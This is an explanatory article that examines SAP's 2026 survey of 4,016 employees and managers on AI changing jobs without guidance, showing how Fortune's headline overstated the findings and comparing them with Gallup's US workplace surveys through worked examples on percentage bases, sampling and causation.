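# SAP's 2026 survey on AI at work and missing guidance for employees

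## The news report and how to read a workplace survey

In December 2026 the American business magazine Fortune reported on a survey of 4,016 employees and managers by SAP, a German company that makes business software. *$250 billion SAP surveyed over 4,000 workers and managers* (Fore, 2026) reports that 88% of employees said AI had already changed their jobs, and that half of those changes happened without proper guidance from superiors. In *Six dimensions for smarter work redesign in the age of AI*, SAP's own account of the survey, the researchers warn that without guidance, employers lose sight of what their staff are doing and whether they are doing it safely. Employees who reshape their own jobs may end up overworked or unsure what they are supposed to achieve.

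SAP was founded in 1972 and employs more than 110,000 people. SAP's *Global Company Information* lists its 2025 revenue as €36.8 billion. Other companies use its software to run their finances, purchasing, supply chains, customer relations and human resources (HR). Its HR product is called SuccessFactors. SAP also sells an AI assistant, Joule, which takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out inside those programs. The company had built more than 200 specialised Joule agents by October 2026, according to *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action* (Taylor, 2026), an article on its news site. It also planned to buy TechWolf, a Belgian firm whose software helps employers close skills gaps. SAP (2026) advertises its HR tools partly as a way to help managers decide how to fill gaps in their workforce.

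SAP sells products for the problem that its survey describes, and it has reportedly been weighing job cuts. The survey came from SAP's *Future of Work Research Lab*, a team of organisational scientists who do research for SuccessFactors and whose findings guide SAP's technology recommendations. Mercer (2026), a consultancy, observes that software vendors often commission a study to find a number that supports a product launch, and holds that SAP's lab works differently. This praise is for the lab's general approach and has little bearing on any particular percentage. SAP's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at the questions, the respondents and the results that the company chose to promote, though it does not make the figures wrong.

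Much of the AI in offices is generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other content on request. *Artificial Intelligence*, the American polling company Gallup's running record of AI at work, shows that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year as of August 2026, and 16% used it daily. Earlier that year, Kemp found in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that about half of users used it for writing and editing, and about half for search or research. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think.

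Unlike a chatbot that answers one question at a time, an agent is a program in which an AI model works through several steps towards a result, using other software as it goes. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) describes an agent that drafts and sends emails, schedules meetings, builds spreadsheets and runs recurring tasks on a timetable, with the user approving its actions. The AI company Anthropic, which makes a similar product, examined 1.2 million anonymised sessions from May 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports that about half of them went on chores common to almost any office job, such as merging scattered status updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a shift within one year from conversations to long-running tasks like these. An employee can now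 hand a whole task to an AI without anyone having decided whether an AI should do it.

### Five kinds of guidance

Guidance here means anything an employer gives staff to direct their use of AI. It covers at least five different things. The example of a clerk who handles suppliers' invoices at a wholesale firm helps to tell them apart.

- Rules on permitted use: the clerk may paste a price list into the company's chatbot, but may not paste in bank details.
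- Training: a colleague spends an hour showing the clerk how to have an agent match invoices to orders, and how to spot a wrong match.
- Manager support: the clerk's manager asks each week how the matching is going and makes time to sort out problems.
- A plan for the job: the firm decides that the agent will match routine invoices, while the clerk handles disputes and approves any payment above €5,000.
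- Instructions on using time saved: the clerk is to spend the freed hours calling suppliers about late deliveries.

A firm can supply any one of these without the rest. If it supplies only rules, a clerk may obey a memo that forbids putting bank details into a chatbot, but nobody has explained how to check the agent's work. With an encouraging manager and no rules, the clerk may try everything, including entering bank details. A well-trained clerk in a firm without a plan for the job can run the agent well and still not know who is responsible for a wrong payment.

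Employers can easily overlook the question of how staff should use the time AI saves, because it arises only once the AI has worked. A clerk who finishes at three o'clock with the help of AI could process more invoices, learn something new or go home. People disagree on who should decide. Among public sector respondents in SAP's *Future of work predictions*, 53% thought that the organisation owns the time AI saves and 47% thought that the employee does. If an employer with a similarly divided workforce gives no guidance, about half the staff will assume the time is theirs and the rest will assume it belongs to the organisation.

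Workplace surveys often have a single question about guidance or support. A clerk who has received a memo and nothing else could truthfully answer yes, thinking of the memo, or no, thinking of help with the job itself. Two surveys of the same firm on the same day could therefore report quite different levels of guidance just because their questions were worded differently.

### What a percentage is a percentage of

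The base of a percentage is the group it is a share of. A firm might have 1,000 employees, of whom 500 use AI. If 400 of those users and no other employees say that AI has changed their job, a report could correctly state that AI has changed the jobs of 40% of employees (400 out of 1,000) or 80% of users (400 out of 500). A headline that gives the 80% figure without the words "of users" makes the effect look twice as large.

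Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index report* (2026) surveyed 20,000 workers in ten countries, all of whom already used AI. It classed 16% of them as advanced users, who, among other things, run agents on multi-step work. If half of a workforce uses AI, as is roughly the case in the United States, 16% of users would be 8% of workers.

Comparisons between two percentages can mislead in the same way when the percentages describe different groups. In May 2026, by Gallup's figures, 36% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that their manager supports their team's use of AI. In August, 26% of all employees said that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for bringing AI into existing work. The two figures cannot be compared directly, because the first covers only about 47% of the workforce that spring. As a share of all employees, manager support falls to about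 17% (36% of 47%), which is lower than the 26% who reported a clear plan. This comparison is still rough, since the dates and the wording of the questions differ.

The base of a percentage can be something other than people. According to the summary line above Fore's article, half of *staff* receive no guidance, but according to the article itself, half of the *changes* happen without it. If one of four employees makes three changes to the job alone, and the other three each make one change under a manager's direction, half of the six changes lack guidance, but only a quarter of the employees do.

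### Who answered, and the margin of error

Researchers question some employees and generalise to the rest. The most reliable way to do this is with a probability sample, in which researchers select people at random and each member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Gallup recruits its panel this way, then surveys a random selection of members online. Because some people never reply, it also weights the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If graduates made up 60% of the replies but only 40% of the workforce, each graduate would count as two-thirds of a person and each non-graduate as one and a half.

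Many commercial surveys use a volunteer online panel instead. People sign up to answer questionnaires, usually for small rewards, and the research company sends out invitations until it has enough replies from each group. This is quick and cheap, especially across many countries, but nobody knows what chance a given worker had of being included, and the people who sign up may differ from those who never would. Weighting can correct the balance of ages or regions, but it can correct for a liking for new technology only if the researchers measured that and know how common it is in the population. SAP describes its 4,016 respondents as global employees and managers but doesn't explain how it found them.

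The distinction decides what a margin of error is worth. Even a perfectly random sample will differ a little from the population by luck, and the margin of error measures how much. For a simple random sample the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving a certain answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier that makes the range wide enough to catch the true figure in about 95 of every 100 such samples. With 4,016 respondents and an answer of 50%, the margin comes to about 1.5 percentage points either way. At 88% it is about 1 point. It widens for subgroups: among 400 respondents from one country, say, an answer of 50% would carry a margin of nearly 5 points.

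None of this covers bias in who was asked. If the imaginary firm were a whole country where half of workers used AI and 80% of those users said it had changed their jobs, the true figure for all workers would be 40%. If AI users were keener on online questionnaires and made up 70% of a volunteer panel, the survey would find about 56% (80% of 70%). With 4,016 respondents, the formula would still give a margin of 1.5 points, although the result would be 16 points too high. Ten times as many respondents would shrink the margin to half a point but would not reduce the 16-point error. Gallup warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add error beyond sampling error, even in its own random samples.

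If the same kind of people join a volunteer panel each year, a large rise from one year to the next probably reflects a real change, even when the figures for each year are off. Those figures, such as the "88%" or the "half", are the least trustworthy results from such a panel.

### What people report, and what caused it

Nearly all the data in a workplace survey is self-reported, so it reflects how respondents remember and understand their own work. Fortune's *How HR can lead the way in an AI-driven future*, a piece from the magazine's Brand Studio section for SAP, cites an October 2025 SAP study in which employees saved an average of 75 minutes a day by using AI. If that figure comes from employees' own estimates, as such figures usually do, employees had to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. People are poor at guessing this, and they may forget to subtract the time they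 spent correcting the output.

Employees may also not know what their employer has done. One in five American workers could not tell Gallup whether their organisation had adopted AI tools. An employee who reports no guidance may therefore work for a firm that issued guidance the employee never read. That answer is still useful, since guidance that staff have never heard of does not direct their work, but it is weaker evidence of what managers did.

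Computer logs, like the sessions Anthropic counted, don't rely on people's memory. But they only show what people did with one product, not whether a manager had asked them to do it.

The last mistake is to treat an association as a cause. Two things are associated when they tend to occur together, which can happen without either causing the other. Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that the share of employees who are engaged, meaning involved in their work and enthusiastic about it, is six points higher in organisations that have adopted AI than in those that have not. Gallup notes that the industries adopting AI may explain this. In an invented example, 40% of staff in technology firms and 28% of staff in shops are engaged, whether or not their employer has adopted AI. If 60% of employees in AI-adopting organisations work in technology and the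 rest in shops, about 35% of them will be engaged. If only 10% of employees in other organisations work in technology and the rest in shops, about 29% of them will be engaged. The six-point gap in this example comes entirely from the mix of industries.

Something similar may explain the gains that individual users report. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that people who use AI at work are more likely to already have good jobs. Among employees who used AI for one or two purposes, 45% told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Wider use could be a result of the benefit rather than its cause, since, as Kemp points out, people who find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it.

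The same doubts apply to guidance. An employer that trains its staff in AI may be better run in other respects, and a manager may give the most support to people who were already keen. A single survey cannot separate the effect of guidance from the effect of the kind of workplace that provides it. The clearest test would be to train some randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest some months later. If that isn't possible, researchers can follow the same employees over time, alongside similar employees whose employers offered nothing. The 88% in the Fortune report is also uncertain because it relies on employees to judge whether AI, rather than a reorganisation or a new boss, changed their work.

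## SAP's survey of 4,016 employees and managers

SAP first published the survey's results in its *Six dimensions* blog post. The British edition, which has the same figures as the American one, was online by 28 July 2026. Two paragraphs near the top contain all the results, and most of the rest explains how employers should divide work between people and AI. At the end, SAP promised a full research report later in the year, which would also cover "potential directions for HR technology".

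In October, Autumn Krauss, the chief scientist who leads SAP's research lab, followed with an article on the company's news site. Fore quotes Krauss as arguing that organisations may be designing the future of work for efficiency when they should be designing it for value. Fore's report for Fortune on 3 December drew on both the article and the blog post. By then the survey's figures were at least four months old. SAP had asked about changes over the past year, so the answers cover twelve months that began no later than July 2025.

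The promised report may be *The future of work we should build*, a new report that SAP was offering by early December to readers who register for it. One chapter covers how to design work to benefit both people and AI, which fits the promise. But in its public description of the report, SAP mentions neither the 4,016 respondents nor any result from the blog post.

SAP's public accounts of the survey leave out the countries covered, the interview dates, how SAP found respondents, any weighting and the wording of the questions. SAP does publish such details for other surveys. *AI Is Causing Entry Level Roles to Evolve, Not Vanish* (2026), for example, gives the polling company, sample, dates and recruitment method.

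SAP also doesn't give the number of managers in the sample. An earlier SAP survey of over 4,000 full-time employees included more than 2,600 people managers, or roughly 65%. If the 2026 sample had a similar mix, most of the "staff" in Fortune's summary line were managers. Managers usually have more freedom than other employees to rearrange their own work, so a sample with many managers would probably include more people who changed their jobs without asking anyone.

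This survey is easy to confuse with SAP's other surveys. SAP questioned 4,019 employees for a separate study of AI agents, and a survey of 8,058 employees supplied data for *The Road Ahead*, a set of predictions about work that the lab published in October 2025. Information about those samples cannot be used to fill in the missing details about the 4,016 employees and managers.

### Which tasks grew and which shrank

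SAP asked respondents how their work had changed over the past year, and has published results for six kinds of task.

| Task | Change | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Leading, managing and supervising | More | 46% |
| Problem-solving | More | 45% |
| Learning new information, skills or tools | More | 45% |
| Routine administrative work | Less | 19% |
| Creative work | Less | 17% |
| Analysing data and creating reports | Less | 17% |

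The increases are much more common than the decreases. At most 19% of respondents reported doing less routine administration, although SAP counts this among the things AI does best. If people are supervising, problem-solving and learning more while few are doing less administration, their jobs may be getting bigger. SAP's figures can't settle this because they show how many people did more or less of a task, not how many hours they spent on it.

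SAP's figures also give either the share of respondents reporting an increase in a task or the share reporting a decrease, but not both. Nobody outside SAP knows how many respondents reported *more* administrative work. If 30% did, then more people would have seen routine administration grow than shrink, and SAP would be wrong to list it among the tasks in decline. The same problem applies to creative work and data analysis. It is less of a concern for the three growing tasks, because more than 45% of respondents would have to report a decrease to reverse the result.

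The largest increase, in leading, managing and supervising, can also be interpreted in more than one way. SAP attributes it to human strengths, such as the judgement and emotional sensitivity needed for a difficult conversation about someone's performance. This explanation assumes that respondents were thinking of supervising people. The invoice clerk at the wholesale firm, who now spends part of each morning checking an agent's matches, might reasonably call that supervising too. Without the wording of the question, it is impossible to know how many respondents meant this kind of supervising. Its first place also means little, since a one-point lead over problem-solving and learning could easily be due to chance, even in a random sample of this size.

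### What the 88% covers

SAP accepts that these changes probably had several causes, but reports that 88% of respondents attributed them "at least in part" to their own use of AI at work.

SAP's 88% includes anyone who said AI was part of the change in their work, however small that part was. Suppose a clerk's firm merges two departments, which doubles the number of suppliers the clerk deals with, and the clerk also starts using a chatbot to draft emails. The merger accounts for nearly all of the change, but the clerk could truthfully say that AI was part of it. The 88% would count this clerk the same as someone whose whole job AI has transformed, so it measures how widespread AI's influence was among the respondents but not how strong it was.

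Respondents can attribute a change to "their use of AI" only if they use it. If 88% of all respondents attributed a change to it, then at least 88% use AI at work, compared with Gallup's figure of 53% for US employees. SAP may have surveyed only AI users, mostly office workers, or people in countries where AI is more common. In any of these cases, the 88% figure would not describe employees in general.

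It is also possible that the 88% is a share of only those respondents who had seen some change, whatever the wording. SAP may not have put the question to people who reported no change, since they had nothing to attribute to AI. If 90% of respondents had seen some change, the share of the whole sample would be 79% (88% of 90%).

SAP may have overstated how many employees feel better supported by AI than by their colleagues. In promoting its research on AI agents, it reports that more than half do. But HRM Asia's *Work with intent*, an interview with Krauss, reports that 40% of those surveyed had turned to AI for emotional support at work, and that more than half of these users felt better supported by AI than by colleagues. If both describe the same result, SAP's web text left out that the figure covers only these users, and the true share of all employees could be as low as about 20%.

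### Who decided on the changes

SAP also asked who had started the changes. In 32% of cases, employees decided on them without guidance from their organisation or manager. In another 18%, employees said the changes had just happened over time. SAP combines the two groups when it writes that jobs changed "with no direction or visibility" in 51% of cases.

The parts add up to 50% rather than 51% because each figure was rounded separately. For instance, shares of 32.4% and 18.3% would round to 32% and 18%, while their sum, 50.7%, would round to 51%. The exact total must be between 50.5% and 51%, because a higher total would have rounded at least one part up to the next whole number.

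Undirected changes made up a narrow majority, at 51% of cases. Even with a random sample of 4,016 people, the margin of error would be 1.5 points, so they might not have been a majority. SAP has not published what respondents said in the other 49% of cases. Some may have followed an instruction from head office, while others may have worked out the change with their manager or chosen "don't know", if the questionnaire offered it. A newspaper could have used the same data to report that someone had directed up to half of the changes in people's jobs, which sounds like a reasonable start for a technology this new.

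SAP's description of the 51% also goes beyond what people told it, partly because it uses the word "visibility". Employees reported who had decided on a change, but the published results don't show whether their managers knew about it. For example, the clerk might start using an agent for reminder letters without asking anyone and tell the manager the next day, so the change would be self-directed but still visible to the manager.

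The larger problem is the 18% whose jobs just changed over time, because their answer, as SAP words it, does not mention guidance. The wholesale firm, for example, might train the clerk to use an invoice-matching agent and issue clear rules for it. The clerk tries it on a few invoices in January, trusts it with more each month, and by December hardly matches any by hand. Asked who decided on this, the clerk might well say that it just happened. The firm never planned the new job, but it did provide guidance. Only the 32% said that they had acted without guidance, so the share of such cases is just under a third, not half.

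The 32% may cover more than one situation. If the answer on the questionnaire was worded like SAP's sentence, it combined two points, that the employee made the decision and that nobody gave any guidance. An employee who made the decision with plenty of help would then have had no accurate answer to choose, unless SAP offered another one.

SAP has a good reason to group the 32% and the 18% together. It mainly wants to know whether anyone deliberately designs the jobs that people now do with AI, and the organisation did not decide what the job should become in either group. The 51% is a reasonable measure of how often a plan for the job was missing, but a poor measure of how often employees lacked rules, training or a manager's support.

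### How Fortune worded the findings

The claims grew as they moved from SAP's blog post to the top of Fortune's article.

| Text | On AI | On guidance |
|---|---|---|
| SAP's blog post | 88% of the sample said changes were due at least partly to their own use of AI | In 51% of cases, employees decided alone or the changes just happened |
| Body of Fore's article | 88% of employees said AI had led to changes in their jobs | Half of those changes came without proper guidance from superiors |
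| Summary line | AI has changed the jobs of 88% of staff | Half have had no guidance from superiors |
| Headline | Bosses are pressing ahead with AI | There is no clear guidance |

The body of the article drops the words "at least in part" and refers to AI in general instead of the employee's own use of AI. An employer's new automated ordering system could change the job of a warehouse worker who never uses AI, and the article's wording would cover this while SAP's does not. The article also describes changes that just happened as changes without proper guidance.

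The summary line goes further by describing staff instead of changes and by turning a lack of *proper* guidance into a lack of *any* guidance. Under SAP's definitions, a clerk with thorough training, written rules and a helpful manager still counts towards the 51% after making one change alone, even though that clerk has had guidance from superiors.

Fortune's summary line may be more accurate than the article beneath it, though, about whether the figures count changes or people. SAP refers to "cases", which could mean either. The 32% and 18% look like shares of people who each picked one answer to a single question about all the changes in their job. If so, about half of the *employees* whose jobs had changed were in the undirected group, and Fore's "half of those changes" is less precise. The claim that these people have had no guidance at all would still be wrong.

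The headline claim, reported by Fortune, that the survey found "bosses are pressing ahead with AI" is the hardest to support. None of the published figures measures what bosses did to promote AI or whether employees felt pressure to use it. SAP would have needed to ask, for example, whether respondents worked under an AI mandate, a requirement to use AI that employers often tie to performance reviews or hiring decisions. If it did, it has not published the answers.

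The survey's results don't show whether employees who changed their own work with AI did so under pressure from their bosses. An employee might rearrange their job alone because a director told everyone to "use AI more" without explaining how, which would fit the headline. But an employee whose boss has never mentioned AI, and who started using it out of curiosity, would give SAP the same answer.

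The headline seems to be based more on Krauss's October article than on the survey. Fore cites that article for the idea that companies may be chasing productivity without a clear vision of what they want AI to accomplish. In the passage Fore quotes, Krauss wrote that organisations without a shared vision "risk" falling back on isolated experiments. Fortune presented something close to this expert's warning as a finding from over 4,000 workers and managers.

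### Combining the 88% and the 51%

SAP hasn't published the share of employees whose jobs changed because of AI without anyone directing the change, which is probably the number readers of the Fortune article want. The other figures put limits on what that share could be.

Suppose first that both percentages, 88% and 51%, are shares of all 4,016 respondents. Then about 3,534 people attributed changes at least partly to AI, 482 did not, and about 2,048 reported undirected changes. The overlap is largest, at 51% of the sample, if all 2,048 were among the 3,534. It is smallest if all 482 people who did not credit AI reported undirected changes, which leaves 1,566 people, or 39% of the sample, with undirected changes that involved AI.

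If SAP asked only the 88% who had decided on the changes, the figure is 51% of 88%, or about 45% of the sample.

The same sums work for the 32% who said that they had acted without guidance.

| What the percentages are shares of | Undirected changes involving AI | Self-directed changes involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both are shares of the whole sample | 39% to 51% | 20% to 32% |
| The share for who decided is a share of the 88% | 45% | 28% |

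If "half of staff" means half of all employees surveyed, it is right only at the very top of the range, and only if changes that just happened count as changes without guidance. The phrase is more accurate if it means half of the employees whose jobs AI had changed, because the undirected group makes up 44% to 58% of them. That share falls to between 23% and 36% if only self-directed changes are counted.

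All of these results depend on SAP having counted people. If it counted separate changes, and some respondents reported several, the share of employees can't be worked out from the published figures. The results would also all be lower if SAP calculated its percentages only from respondents who had noticed some change. For instance, if 80% of the sample had noticed one, the 45% would become 36% of the whole sample.

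A reasonable reading is that between a fifth and a third of respondents changed their own jobs with AI and without guidance, and that between two-fifths and a half saw AI change their jobs without a decision from above. Both shares would be substantial in a real workforce, but they describe SAP's respondents, and the doubts about who those respondents were apply here too.

### The 72% of executives

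Directly after the survey results, Fore reports that 72% of C-suite leaders (top executives such as chief financial officers) said most organisations claiming to transform work with AI were just automating existing jobs faster. Fore links this figure to the survey with the word "meanwhile", so a reader could easily assume the executives were among the 4,016 people surveyed.

The executives behind the 72% figure were probably not among the 4,016 people surveyed. SAP presents the figure as a result from its new report but describes the 4,016 only as employees and managers. SAP has also surveyed executives separately before, and HRM Asia mentions earlier SAP research with 500 of them. SAP's public description of the new report does not give the number of executives behind the 72%. If SAP again surveyed about 500 and chose them at random, the margin of error would be about 4 points.

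The 72% figure is a share of executives, not of companies. It shows that executives are sceptical about claims of transformation, and they were judging other organisations as well as, or instead of, their own. Similarly, if 72% of drivers believe that most drivers break the speed limit, it doesn't follow that 72% of drivers break it, or even that most do, because the drivers may be going by what they see on the road or read in the news. The executives' scepticism is still worth knowing about, since many of them have made such claims or paid consultants who did.

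SAP does not word the result consistently. *SAP Accelerates Autonomous HCM* (Sundaresan, 2026), an article on SAP's news site, omits the word "most" and says the executives believe that organisations claiming to transform work are primarily automating existing *processes*. This wording leaves out the possibility that an executive could think most such organisations merely automate while a large minority do something better.

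Automating an existing job is different from failing to guide the person who does it. The wholesale firm might have an agent match invoices exactly as the clerk used to, put this in writing, train the clerk to check the results, and say what to do with the free hours. An executive would be right to say that the firm was just automating an existing job faster, even though the clerk had every kind of guidance.

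A more relevant result is that 65% of the executives SAP surveyed said organisations were automating HR work without strategically redeploying the resulting capacity, meaning without deciding what people should do with the time saved. This result covers only HR departments and is again an opinion about organisations in general.

Sundaresan reports that 88% of executives say redesigning work and roles creates significant value for a business. This figure is unrelated to the 88% of employees and managers who saw changes from their use of AI, and the match appears to be a coincidence.

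### SAP's interest in the result

Sundaresan's article shows how quickly SAP's research can turn into a sales argument. It opens with the 72% of executives who see mere automation, then cites the 88% who see value in redesigning work and adds that executives rank HR as the main owner of that redesign. It concludes that HR leaders are therefore looking for technology to help them, and the rest of the article introduces SAP's new HR software and the planned purchase of TechWolf. HR departments, the main customers for SuccessFactors, can use SAP's research to argue that work needs redesigning and that they should lead the effort, using tools that SAP sells.

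The employee survey is useful to SAP in a similar way. If jobs are drifting, as the blog post puts it, employers need a method for redesigning them, and SAP is developing one. The survey would have been a much weaker introduction to that method if it had found that managers directed nearly all of the changes.

Autumn Krauss, one of the researchers, has relevant expertise but limited independence. SAP's profile *Autumn D. Krauss, PhD* describes Krauss as an organisational psychologist with more than 20 years of experience in applied research and consulting, and lists guiding the direction of HR technology as part of the job. Mercer's favourable verdict on the lab also has limits, because it comes from Cooper's *From possible to responsible* (2026), which was about a one-day event that SAP held for analysts in California, where Krauss presented the lab's approach. Cooper also advised SAP to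 "show your work" by publishing the decisions behind its products, which would be good advice for the survey too.

A better defence is that SAP published numbers that weaken its own story. A company that only wanted to advertise AI would be unlikely to report that no more than 19% of respondents were doing less routine administration. SAP also said that the changes probably had several causes, and it gave the 32% and the 18% separately, so readers can see how much of the 51% consists of people who said nothing about guidance. Fortune reported none of these details.

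SAP's commercial interest shows more in its choice of words and categories than in its numbers. It called the changes "drifting", assumed that managers could not see them, and counted gradual change as a failure of direction. Each of these choices makes the problem look bigger. Readers can correct for them because SAP published the separate figures, but they can't correct for results it did not publish. The most useful unpublished result would be a breakdown of the other 49%. If most of those employees agreed with a manager on what to hand over to AI, a large part of the surveyed workforce is already doing roughly what SAP recommends. If most were merely told to use a new tool, the problem is larger than the 51% suggests.

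## Gallup's surveys of American employees

Gallup publishes most of the details about survey methods that SAP leaves out. It recruits its panel of about 100,000 members by dialling random phone numbers and writing to random addresses, and nobody can join without an invitation. Gallup weights members' answers to match the US population by gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Every quarter it sends a web questionnaire to members who have jobs. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that 23,717 employees answered in February 2026. A local news report, *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026), gives 21,648 respondents and a margin of error of about one percentage point for August.

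Not all of the employees surveyed answer the questions about AI. Makridis (2026) analysed the same panel in *The Organizational Transmission of AI* and counted roughly 10,000 answers to those questions each quarter. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about one percentage point.

Gallup recruits its panel at random, but its figures for AI use may still be slightly too high. About 10% of the people it invites join the panel, and about 40% of members answer a typical survey (Gallup, 2022), so about 4 in 100 of those invited end up answering. People interested in AI may be more likely to reply. The web questionnaires also miss the roughly one in five members whom Gallup can't reach by email, and who probably use AI less than others.

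### The 2026 figures and their bases

Gallup reports some results as shares of all employees and others as shares of employees whose organisation has adopted AI.

| Finding | Date | Base | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work a few times a year or more | August | All employees | 53% |
| Use AI at work a few times a week or more | August | All employees | 32% |
| Say their organisation has integrated AI | August | All employees | 49% |
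| Say it has communicated an AI plan | August | All employees | 26% |
| Say AI has helped their productivity | May | Employees in AI-adopting organisations | 65% |
| Strongly agree that their manager supports the team's AI use | May | Employees in AI-adopting organisations | 36% |
| Strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done | May | Employees in AI-adopting organisations | 14% |

Before asking employees about their AI use, Gallup defines AI broadly as a computer doing or improving a task that a person normally does. The 53% who use AI include both people who opened a chatbot three times last year and people who run agents all day. About 21% of employees (53% minus 32%) use AI, but less often than a few times a week.

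Frequent use is growing slightly faster than overall use. Between February and August, the share of employees using AI at all rose from 50% to 53%, and the share using it at least a few times a week rose from 28% to 32%. Makridis tracked the same people across surveys and found that most of the growth in frequent use after 2024 came from occasional users who began using AI more.

The 49% is a share of employees, although Gallup's commentary at one point calls it a share of organisations. The two shares can differ greatly. Suppose a town has one factory of 500 people and 50 shops of 10 people each. If only the factory uses AI, half of employees work for an employer that uses it, but only about 2% of employers do.

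The 14% counts only employees who strongly agreed that AI had transformed work, not those who merely agreed. It also concerns the whole organisation, so an invoice clerk whose own job had changed completely might not strongly agree if the warehouse and the sales team carried on as before. The 14% is a share of employees in AI-adopting organisations, who made up 47% of all employees in May, so it comes to about 7% of all employees.

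Workplaces also change for reasons unrelated to AI. In February, 27% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that their workplace had changed in disruptive ways to a large or very large extent over the past year, compared with 17% in organisations without AI. If the two groups of organisations were otherwise alike, AI would account for only 10 of the 27 percentage points. But they differ in size and industry, so this is a rough estimate.

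### Testing SAP's 88%

SAP's 88% cannot describe American employees as a whole, because it can include only people who use AI, and only 53% of American employees use it at least a few times a year. If 88% of those users said AI had changed their jobs, they would make up 47% of all employees (88% of 53%).

The gap looks wider in a separate survey. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. The figure comes from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a nationally representative survey and excludes other kinds of AI. The tracker estimates that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of all working hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, that is about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week for the average user. The estimated time saved is about 23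 minutes a day per user, compared with 75 minutes in SAP's earlier study.

The timing of the surveys cannot explain the gap, since Gallup found 52% using AI in May and SAP had published its results by late July. Gallup's broad definition of AI can't explain it either, because it should make use look more common.

The simplest explanation is that SAP surveyed only people who use AI. As a share of users, 88% would be believable, since even a small contribution from AI counts.

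A sample full of office workers and managers would explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises* that 76% of employees in technology used AI at least a few times a year in August 2025, as did 58% in finance and 57% in professional services. Use among all employees has risen by eight points since then. If it rose by the same amount in technology, a sample made up entirely of technology workers would reach 84%, still short of 88%. A sample of only senior leaders would probably fall short too, since Makridis's figures suggest that roughly 70% of them were using AI by late 2025.

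SAP may have calculated the 88% only from respondents who had noticed some change in their work. For that to fit the American rate of use, no more than about 60% of respondents could have noticed a change, because 88% of 60% is 53%. Every AI user in the sample, including those who hardly ever use it, would also have to have noticed a change and given AI some of the credit. A narrower base could therefore explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

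Many of SAP's respondents may live in countries where AI is more common at work than in the United States. But for this to explain the whole gap, the average rate of use across the countries SAP covered would have to be at least 88%.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. SAP could mostly settle the question by publishing the share of its respondents who use AI at work.

### Who has heard of an AI plan

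Gallup asks employees whether their organisation has communicated a clear plan or strategy for integrating AI into its current business practices. In August, 26% said yes. Gallup calls this a "strategy vacuum".

Many of those employees work in organisations that may have no AI use to plan for. Of every 100 employees, 49 say their organisation has integrated AI. The table shows the results if only those organisations have AI plans.

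| Out of 100 employees | Has heard of a plan | Has not |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation has integrated AI | 26 | 23 |
| It has not, or the employee doesn't know | 0 | 51 |

In AI-adopting organisations, up to 53% of employees (26 out of 49) have heard of a plan. The share of employees who use AI is also 53%, but this is a coincidence. Of the 74 employees who haven't heard of a plan, 51 work for an employer that, as far as they know, has no AI and so doesn't need a plan for it. The true share in AI-adopting organisations may be lower than 53%, since some employers announce a plan before they introduce any AI. If 4 of the 26 employees who have heard of a plan worked for such employers, the share would be 45%.

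Gallup's figures look worse for employers when only AI users are counted. If 53 of every 100 employees use AI and only 26 have heard of a plan, at least 27 use AI without having heard of one. That is just over half of all users, and the share is higher if anyone who has heard of a plan doesn't use AI. Among people who use AI a few times a week or more, the minimum is about a fifth (6 out of 32). So a probability sample supports a claim close to SAP's, that at least half of the Americans who use AI at work know of no clear plan from their employer.

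An organisation can have guidance on AI without having a plan for it, however. Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years* reports that in 2025, 22% of employees said their organisation had communicated a plan, while 30% said it had guidelines or policies for using AI. A yes to the question about a plan can also mean very little, since employees might count a director's email about making the firm more efficient with AI as a clear strategy.

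Senior employees are more likely to know what their employer has done about AI. When Gallup first offered "don't know" as an answer to its question about integrating AI, in August 2025, 23% of employees chose it. The share was 26% among employees who don't manage anyone and 7% among leaders. Some organisations probably have plans that they have shared with managers but not with other staff.

The new "don't know" answer also made the older figures misleading. In May 2025, 44% of employees said that their organisation had adopted AI. Three months later only 37% did, because people who had been guessing could now say that they didn't know, not because employers had abandoned AI.

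Plans may not be keeping up with adoption. Makridis, whose data end in the first quarter of 2026, found that 26% of employees had heard of a clear plan. If that figure comes from the same yes-or-no question, the share was still 26% in August, although the share who said their organisation had integrated AI rose from 41% to 49%. The maximum possible share of employees in AI-adopting organisations who had heard of a plan would then have fallen from 63% to 53%.

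### Manager support and engagement

In its July 2026 report on engagement, Gallup found that 48% of employees who said their manager actively supports the team's use of AI were engaged, compared with 30% of those who did not. Engagement was also 15 points higher among employees whose organisation had a clear plan than among those whose organisation did not. Among employees who used AI frequently and had both a plan and manager support, 53% were engaged, compared with 31% of all US employees.

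These large gaps don't show that supporting AI use makes people engaged, partly because of how Gallup measures engagement. It asks, among other things, whether employees know what is expected of them, whether someone encourages their development and whether their opinions count. A good manager improves the answers to all of these with or without AI. A clerk who has always had an attentive manager was probably engaged before the firm bought its first AI tool. When the same manager helps the clerk use the tool, Gallup records an engaged employee with manager support.

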